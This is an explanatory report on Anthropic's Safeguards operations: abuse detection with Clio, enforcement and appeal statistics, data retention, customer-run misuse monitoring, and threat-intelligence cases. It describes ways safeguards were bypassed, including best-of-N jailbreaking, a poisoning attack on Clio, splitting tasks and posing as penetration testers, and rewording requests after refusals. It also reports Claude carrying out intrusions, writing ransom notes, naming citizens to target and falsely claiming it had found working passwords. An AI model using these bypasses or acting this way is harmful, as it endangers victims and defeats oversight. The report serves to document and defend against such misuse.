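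Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection when Anthropic uses it for research. Models leave private information out of the conversation descriptions and the group summaries, and the software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A final check removes any summary that still contains private details.

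When Safeguards uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This makes sense because a minimum size could hide a ring of five accounts, but it protects users' privacy much less than when Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude.

Clio helped Safeguards find several kinds of coordinated abuse:

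- Many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be automated and working together.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it closed these because they were coordinated.
- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission.

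Designated staff reviewed the conversations in each case before Anthropic removed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based only on Clio's groups, because a suspicious group might include some innocent users.

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then looked for topics where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. At the time, the classifiers wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people asking for help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

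Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that a type of abuse isn't happening.

Outside researchers have challenged the privacy protections in Clio's research version, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of the system by adding malicious conversations to its data. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic medical conversations they targeted. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger.

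Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It later reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an attacker who adds conversations to expose someone. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system.

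### Matching images of child abuse

To detect images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic computes a hash of each uploaded picture, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, and checks it against databases of known material. This method can't recognize images that aren't yet in a database, so Anthropic also uses a classifier trained to detect new material.

In the US, companies report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%, and the classifier for 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

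The matching covers Anthropic's own products. For web search, Anthropic and its outside search provider also block web addresses that contain such material, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

### The steps of enforcement

Anthropic has several ways to respond to a suspected violation:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Anthropic adds instructions to Claude's system prompt, for example if a user seems to be writing spam | Software |
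| Stopped answer | Claude doesn't answer, or stops partway | Software |
| Warning | Anthropic tells the user that their prompts seem to break the rules | Software or staff |
| Throttling | Anthropic limits how much the account can use Claude | Not disclosed |
| Suspension | The user or organization loses access, possibly for a limited time | Software or staff, with review on request |
| Termination | Anthropic closes the account | Software or staff, with a right to appeal |
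| Block on new accounts | Anthropic stops fraudulent accounts from being created or used | Probably software |

Anthropic can terminate an account at once in a severe case, so users don't necessarily go through these steps in order. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as a reason for a ban. Other reasons include breaking the terms of service and creating an account in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

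It is unclear how often a person decides to ban an account. In the early system Anthropic described, people mainly audited the software and decided difficult cases, and the number of bans suggests that software still makes most of the decisions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would have taken 190,000 hours, roughly the work of 190 full-time reviewers for six months. Anthropic could hire that many people, but a minute isn't long enough to understand a disputed case. Many of the banned accounts may well have been fake ones that software can identify without reading much.

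Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic puts an organization on hold because of unusual activity, its members can ask for a review even if their own accounts are in good standing.

### What the ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every half-year in its Transparency Hub. The success rates below are calculated from its rounded numbers.

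| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Sent to NCMEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

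Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so the rise could reflect more abuse, better detection, more users or a wave of fake accounts. Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In its figures for early 2025, it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but from the next period it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The NCMEC figures aren't fully comparable either, since one report can cover several pieces of content.

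In the latest figures, 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, or about 10.6%. This doesn't mean that 10.6% of bans were mistakes, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they are unlikely to be typical. Someone running a thousand fake accounts probably won't contest each ban, while a paying customer who has lost access to their work has a good reason to appeal. But some people with a strong case will give up or switch to another company.

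The published figures are consistent with very different rates of wrongful bans. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and there were no other mistakes, the rate would be 42,000 in 11.4 million, or about 0.4%. If 1% of the 11 million banned users who didn't appeal were also innocent, there would be another 110,000 wrongful bans, and the rate would be about 1.3%. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the rate would be 10.6%.

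Anthropic also decides the appeals itself. It may reject some valid ones, or restore some accounts out of leniency. Independent reviewers would get a better measure by examining a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

The rise in the success rate of appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is still a bad sign, though Anthropic might have become more generous or better at correcting its errors. It reversed about 25 times as many bans as in the previous six months, while total bans rose only eightfold.

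Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. In its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese article on the history of Claude bans, puts revenue for the period at about $33 billion, which would make the rule-breakers' share $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. This revenue gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient with large customers, though the filing doesn't show that it has been.

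### Complaints about mistaken bans

The best-documented recent complaints come from users in Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), people there began reporting bans on October 1, 2026, and one of them had paid $200 a month for over a year. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so it was probably entitled to close these accounts.

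Bans of Russians who live elsewhere are harder to explain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and, two days later, banned him without explanation immediately after he uploaded his passport for an identity check. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. In a letter to one of them, Anthropic cited automated "signals" of Usage Policy violations and said its team had reviewed them, but it didn't specify what the user had done. Another user appealed without success.

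Meduza found no rule against particular nationalities in Anthropic's policy on supported countries. Anthropic may be treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives, but it hasn't confirmed this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some Chinese citizens lost their accounts after an identity check and others kept them. The complaints come mostly from social media, and outsiders can't see what else Anthropic knew about these accounts.

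Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses identity checks for security and compliance, but that the company hasn't publicly addressed the Russian cases. Earlier, in April, a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases of possible fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

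Anthropic then updated its privacy policy, effective July 8. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* describes the update as part of an enhanced appeals process. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the change affected a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and let them appeal the flag. But the Miami Herald notes that the policy's wording is broader and also covers "routine platform integrity checks". If the Russian users' reports are accurate, some people have lost access through a process that Anthropic presented as a way to appeal.

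Users also complain that appeals are slow. No AI Lockout, a campaign website, argues that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", while people with a large audience can get a company's attention by posting in public. Anthropic says on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. It doesn't publish how long an appeal usually takes.

### Users at risk and minors

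Safeguards sometimes needs to protect the user. When someone talks about suicide, the goal is to change what Claude says and point the person toward support rather than ban them, which could cut them off when they most need help. Anthropic works with the crisis specialist ThroughLine on this.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub links to its public protocol for responding to signs of suicide and self-harm risk. The hub has no figures on how often the company detects such conversations, what Claude then does or whether it helps. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about this part of Safeguards' work from the ban figures. A low number of interventions could mean either that few users were at risk or that Anthropic failed to detect those who were. Anthropic uses Clio to study the emotional effects of using Claude, and the findings can influence its protections.

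Anthropic requires users of its own consumer products to be at least 18 and can ban anyone younger. According to SQ Magazine, a company called Yoti checks users' ages on the free and individual paid plans, and another, Persona, checks identities.

Age detection sometimes misses children, who then keep using a service meant for adults, and sometimes wrongly flags adults, who may have to provide an identity document or a face scan to regain access. TMTPost describes a user in mainland China who had used Claude for over a year before losing his account because Anthropic's system judged him to be under 18. He had expected to be banned at some point because Claude isn't available in China, but the reason baffled him. If he is an adult, Anthropic gave the wrong reason, though its location rules would have justified the ban anyway.

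Banning a minor also ends any help the minor was getting from Claude. A 16-year-old who tells Claude about self-harm needs support as well as protection from a product for adults, and closing the account provides only the protection. Minors can still use Claude through some other companies' products, which must follow separate guidelines in the Usage Policy.

### When Anthropic can't identify the user

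Anthropic knows much less about people who reach Claude through another company's product. Suppose a homework app has 50,000 users and one of them keeps trying to write scam emails. Anthropic may see all the requests as coming from a single customer, the app's developer. An account summary would then cover all 50,000 users, and one person's scam emails could easily go unnoticed.

Developers can solve part of this problem by giving each user an ID and sending it to Anthropic with every request. In *API Safeguards Tools*, a guide for developers, Anthropic makes this optional and asks them to hash the IDs first. Anthropic can then tell that the same person sent several suspicious requests, but only the developer can work out who it is.

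Developers therefore have to do much of the enforcement. Anthropic advises them to require sign-up, explain the rules, and warn, throttle or suspend people who repeatedly break them. Developers can also limit what users may ask, use Anthropic's free safety filters or set up their own human review. These are suggestions, but a developer who fails to prevent violations can lose access to Claude, which would also cut off the homework app's other 49,999 users. Anthropic's warnings to developers depend on the level of violations across their whole account, so a large app with a few persistent abusers might not trigger one.

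Businesses can also use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's guide advises Bedrock customers to turn on storage of prompts and answers in their own Amazon account so that they can review them. Clio's safety runs had gaps in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues mention a subset of traffic from Anthropic's own API but none from cloud providers, and they excluded trusted organizations with zero data retention agreements.

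Stricter identity checks wouldn't fully solve this. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter, points out that verifying an account shows who signed the contract but not which of a company's 40,000 employees is typing. The newsletter isn't a strong source on Anthropic's systems, but this point doesn't require inside knowledge. Anthropic would need help from the employer, and possibly the cloud provider, to identify that person.

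## How long conversations are kept and who may review them

Account summaries and Clio can only find abuse in stored conversations. Longer storage helps Safeguards, but it also leaves more confidential material on a company's servers, where staff might read it or someone might steal it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has tightened its storage rules for its most capable models and later changed who holds the records for some large customers.

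### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose that each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 78%

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company stores conversations with its most capable models, citing espionage by governments, data extortion and repeated attempts at misuse. If Anthropic deleted each request right after checking it, it could not connect 300 repeated attempts to one another, but the repetition is easy to spot when the requests are stored.

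Someone using a bank's stolen access key may send requests that look like any programmer's, and only a comparison with the bank's normal activity would show that something has changed. AI agents can also spread an attack over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

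Stored conversations also let investigators search for earlier cases of a newly discovered kind of abuse. If Safeguards discovers one on June 30 and conversations are kept for 30 days, it can search back to the start of the month. Older conversations have been deleted unless a classifier flagged them at the time, which is unlikely for a kind of abuse that nobody knew about.

None of this shows that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for storing data for a "meaningful period". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had already completed an internal report in April 2026 on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, but it hasn't published the report.

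### The current storage periods

How long Anthropic stores a conversation depends on the product, the model and the customer's contract.

| Type of conversation | How long Anthropic stores it |
| --- | --- |
| Consumer plans | Five years if the user allows training on it, otherwise 30 days |
| API, with Fable or Mythos 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | 30 days |
| API, with other models | Usually 30 days |
| API, with zero data retention | Not stored after Claude has answered |
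| An organization's chats on Claude.ai | As long as the organization chooses, unless a user deletes them sooner |
| Transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on an organization's computers, for compliance checks | Six years, unless the organization sets another period |
| Flagged conversations | Up to two years |

Anthropic announced the consumer retention periods in August 2025. Most of the other periods come from its developer guide *API and data retention*, as it stood in early December 2026.

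The guide is confusing about whether Anthropic keeps conversations from ordinary API use. It says Anthropic doesn't retain them by default, except for the six Fable and Mythos models. But it calls 30-day storage the "standard" setting, and customers have to ask for zero data retention. A developer without a zero data retention agreement should probably assume that Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days.

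Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if they flag a session, it may keep the conversation itself for up to two years. Some features also need storage to work. For example, Anthropic keeps data from batch processing, which handles many requests at once, for 29 days. The API doesn't generally stop customers with zero data retention from using these features, so a programmer could store confidential data without realizing it.

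### Who may read a stored conversation

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the conversations it stores under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged a conversation as potentially harmful. The company records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Some organizations can use their own encryption keys and get records of when Anthropic looked at their data.

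These restrictions are meaningful, but Anthropic gives a flag as only one example of a reason for review and doesn't list the others. It also doesn't publish how many reviewers there are or how many conversations they read.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, the stored conversations stay with the cloud provider. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it doesn't share them with the companies whose models it offers. Anthropic's reviewers therefore don't have the same access to them.

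### Resistance to the 30-day rule

The 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But organizations with zero data retention had to turn on storage for at least part of their account to use the model. Until they did, the API rejected their requests.

Many regulated businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't easily use Fable. If a bank lets a new supplier store its data, it may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and show that the storage meets its internal rules. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and strict rules govern who may read them. These companies generally had staff who were trained and cleared to review such material, but Anthropic's reviewers were outsiders.

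Data retention is also a problem for evaluators who keep their test questions secret. A test loses much of its value if the questions end up in a model's training data, because the model can then do well by remembering the answers. Anthropic promises not to train on stored data without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that. Questions about dangerous biology might also trigger the classifiers, in which case Anthropic could keep them for up to two years and its staff could read them.

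On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alternative to its 30-day storage rule for businesses. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away from the rule after pushback. That is true for customers who qualify, but other organizations must still accept 30-day storage to use Fable.

Competition may have contributed to the change. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which also lets customers keep the data on their own infrastructure, according to The Stack.

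### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The system separates two jobs that Anthropic would otherwise do itself. Software still looks for misuse, but the customer holds the records and reviews the alerts. With all the options turned on, it works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a separate copy after the transfer.
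2. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who can see them and logs each access.
3. An automated system analyzes a rolling window of recent traffic, across sessions and accounts. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen or leaked credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer can send the alert to the software its security team already uses.
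5. The customer's security team reads the conversations behind the alert and decides whether the misuse is real. It then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Suppose someone steals an access key from a programmer at an insurance company. On Monday, the thief asks Claude to explain how the company's login system works. On Wednesday, they ask for a script that tests many passwords, and on Friday for a way to copy a large database without slowing it down. A programmer could have a good reason for each request. But the system can analyze all three together and detect that they came at 3 a.m. from a key that its owner normally uses during the day. The insurer's security team gets an alert, checks with the programmer and cancels the key.

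Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't give the length of the rolling window. If it were four days, the window would never contain both the thief's first and last requests. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for attackers to plan around it, but outsiders also can't judge how well the system would catch a slow attack.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could store its own records but still let Anthropic's staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and for moving the data.

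Anthropic says none of the options change the model's behavior, price or usage limits. But customers who turn off review by Anthropic's staff can't start new batch jobs or run sessions on Anthropic's service for running agents. On the Fable and Mythos models, customers who use their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs, which make Claude answer in a fixed format.

### The rollout so far

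Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and make it broadly available in the fall of 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic lacked the stored records for them that it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. It seems to have accepted more risk to avoid losing these customers' business.

A public beta opened to eligible organizations on November 23. Pogorelec reports that it covers Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, and the Claude Platform, whether used directly or through AWS. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. On Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment.

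The change may take longer to reach Bedrock customers in full. According to AWS, eligible customers keep zero data retention until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will store their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS describes customer-owned storage and encryption keys as planned features, but Pogorelec's account of the beta includes Bedrock. AWS may not have updated its page.

### When the reviewer works for the customer

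The design largely answers the confidentiality objection because Anthropic's software reads the conversations but no one at the company does. Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the system gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". But Wells Fargo and more than 100 other customers helped design it. Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval doesn't show that the system suits smaller companies or catches misuse well.

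The obvious weakness is that the people who review an alert work for the same organization as the people who may have caused it. How much this matters depends on who is misusing Claude:

- If an outsider has stolen a key, the company is the victim and has every reason to investigate.
- If an ordinary employee is misusing Claude, the security team will usually want to stop them, though managers might protect a valuable colleague.
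- If a member of the security team is responsible, they might be able to close their own case.
- If the company's leaders approve of the misuse, nobody inside has much reason to report it.

Anthropic argues that a human reviewer is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and that in regulated industries the reviewer needs to work for the customer. Large companies already monitor their staff for insider threats. A bank's security team also knows which employees are supposed to be testing the bank's defenses, so it may well judge an alert better than an outsider.

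This is a good reply for theft and most employee misconduct, but it doesn't deal with a dishonest customer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert or wrongly reports that it was harmless. Anthropic can limit the risk by choosing carefully who qualifies. The classifiers that block individual requests also keep working whatever the security team does, but the new monitoring is meant to catch what those classifiers miss.

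Even honest customers need staff to review the alerts, and Help Net Security notes that regulated firms now have to provide those staff themselves. A large bank can do that, but a small company might have only one security engineer, who could start ignoring alerts if most turned out to be false. Anthropic hasn't published a false positive rate for the system.

The design gives up the independent human review that the June rule allowed. But many of these customers previously had zero data retention, so no one could look for patterns across their requests. If banks would otherwise have kept that arrangement or used another company's model, the new system probably detects more misuse.

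### Learning from attacks on other customers

When Anthropic's own staff investigate an attack on one customer, they can look for the same method elsewhere and use what they find to improve the classifiers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes this harder because Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, the alerts don't quote them, and Anthropic doesn't use the data to train models or classifiers.

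A criminal group could also steal keys from ten businesses and do a tenth of the work with each, so that each business held only a small part of the evidence. Anthropic says the system connects activity across time and accounts, but its announcement doesn't mention comparing different companies' records. That would be especially difficult when Amazon runs the monitoring for some customers and Google runs it for others.

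Anthropic can still learn from the security teams' reports, from consumer accounts and from customers who allow its staff to review conversations. If it finds a new attack method in any of these sources, it can presumably update the monitoring software for everyone. It is less likely to learn about methods that appear only inside banks or hospitals, unless those customers describe them in enough detail.

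## Investigations and published threat reports

Safeguards' threat intelligence team, which Klein heads, investigates the most serious misuse of Claude, such as espionage, weapons development and large-scale fraud. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the first of four public reports on this work, described the team as a "safety net" that finds harms Anthropic's standard detection misses. Anthropic has also published a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse. These publications are the main public evidence of how people misuse Claude.

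### How an investigation works

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team's web page, divides the work into six steps:

1. Detect: leads come from Anthropic's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.
2. Investigate: the team reviews the activity to work out what someone was doing and how.
3. Attribute: if there is enough evidence, the team identifies who was responsible.
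4. Disrupt: Anthropic bans the accounts involved.
5. Strengthen: Safeguards uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product protections.
6. Share: Anthropic may pass on what it learned to governments, other companies and the public.

Some leads come from outside Anthropic. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account mass-producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

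Other leads start with a blocked request. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the project, Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Bans often stop misuse only briefly, which makes the last two steps more important.

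Users sometimes make attribution easier by revealing who they are. Iranian propagandists hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but repeatedly told Claude their employers and job titles. In harder cases, Anthropic states how confident it is. For example, it has only low confidence that a man or team recruiting Uyghur informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

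Anthropic labels each group it tracks with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. It doesn't explain the numbers, but in the latest report the first digit mostly seems to show where a group comes from (1 for China, 2 for Russia, 3 for Iran) and the second often shows the type of misuse (6 for distillation, 7 for weapons). A label can cover more than one organization. GTG-34001, for example, covers operations at three Iranian institutions.

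Investigators also try to judge uplift, meaning how much more harm a group did with AI than it could have done without it. In cyber cases they consider speed, scale and depth. One criminal group showed speed by going from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and another showed scale by attacking roughly thirty AI companies in four days. Depth is harder to define, but it might include the several days that Russian-linked hackers spent analyzing a drone's vision system. Anthropic doesn't publish scores for any of the three, and it rarely has a good record of what the same people could do before they used AI.

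### The reports of 2025

Anthropic's March 2025 report, published on April 23, centered on a company that sold political influence. The company ran more than 100 fake social media accounts and used Claude to decide which posts each should like, share, comment on or ignore. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The investigators used Clio and hierarchical summarization to find patterns in the conversations. In three smaller cases, involving security cameras, fake job offers and a novice writing malware, Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone had succeeded.

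By August, the main case was a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that this person, labeled GTG-2002, may have hit at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped with the intrusions, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. The same report covers North Koreans who relied on Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs, apparently to raise money for the country's weapons programs.

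The November report covers a single espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the cyberattack. In the lead case eight months earlier, Claude managed fake accounts. Models became more capable in that time, but Anthropic also favors novel cases, so we would expect each report to contain something more advanced than the last even if ordinary misuse hardly changed.

### The September 2026 report

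Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is much longer than the earlier reports. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. The table counts each labeled group as one case, except in biology, where it counts each numbered case study.

| Area | Cases | Example, as Anthropic describes it |
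| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber operations | 6 | A French-speaking activist attacked European political organizations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | 9 | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles |
| Surveillance | 10 | A consultant built a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards |
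| Scams and fraud | 1 | A Chinese studio's dating apps used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | 5 | A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A group in Yemen developed guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation | 7 | Alibaba copied Claude's reasoning to train its own models |

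All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, also involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that Fable's protections work, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months and some misuse from those months may not have been discovered yet.

Two of the cases provide better evidence. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 only, because classifiers on the stronger Claude models blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections they considered weaker. Strong protections on one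 model can therefore lead people to switch to another, which helps only if the other model is less capable.

Anthropic is fairly candid about where its protections failed. Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who then made more progress by splitting the work into small pieces. On the dating apps, Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled, including some with people who disclosed serious illness or distress.

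In other cases, two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins with both medical and military uses. The biology classifier worked as designed but didn't block most of this work, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users.

A ban can also come too late. The Malian surveillance system runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a different AI model, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development but left the system running.

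The influence operations seem to have accomplished less. Anthropic rates them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads, from a single community upward. Of the eight operations it rated, one was in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. The category four operation, in the Central African Republic, had a real radio station to broadcast its material. Most of the other content got little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic often sees these campaigns while people are still preparing them, so it can stop some before they find an audience, but it can't follow the content once it leaves Claude.

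### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

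The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity companies that were testing their clients' defenses. This deception got past Claude's training, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't specify which system detected the attack or how long the attackers had been active by then.

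Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person reviews the results for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time is at most about 14%. That is roughly consistent with the estimate, but Anthropic doesn't define how it measured work across the whole campaign.

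Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It claimed to have found working passwords when it hadn't and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The team used Claude extensively to analyze the data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

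Anthropic hasn't named the victims, disclosed how many accounts the attackers used, or explained why it has high confidence that a state was behind the attacks.

### The Russian-linked group GTG-20006

Anthropic's findings on GTG-20006 are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and companies that supply military drones.

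Claude contributed at every stage. It gathered information on targets, set up phishing campaigns, ran parts of the intrusions and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. One of the group's workflows tested its malware against security products. If they detected the malware, AI agents changed and retested it until it went undetected. Security companies normally slow attackers down by publishing ways to recognize their tools, but attackers who can automate these changes recover much faster. The human operators mainly stepped in to adjust the workflows.

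The group also attacked people indirectly by breaking into at least three companies that manage Wi-Fi for hotels and redirecting some guests to pages that tried to install malware. Separately, it broke into a North African government agency and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

On July 31, before Anthropic's report came out, Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation of the hotel attacks. Microsoft attributes the attacks to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, and dates the group's AI-assisted phishing to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May. It found that AI supported a significant portion of the operations. Both companies describe malware whose name suggests a cloud synchronization service. The security company ReliaQuest had reported on part of the activity on July 23.

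This is good outside evidence that the attacks happened and that the attackers used AI, but not that the AI was Claude. Microsoft doesn't name the model, and the link between its findings and GTG-20006 comes from Anthropic. The two investigations weren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help.

Anthropic reveals less about its response here than in most of the other cases. It says that in all the cyber cases it disrupted the activity, strengthened its protections and shared intelligence where appropriate, but it doesn't describe a specific change that followed from this one. It also doesn't disclose how it found the group, how many accounts the group had, or when the group started and stopped using Claude. Microsoft's dates suggest that the wider operation lasted at least five months.

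### Alibaba and illicit distillation

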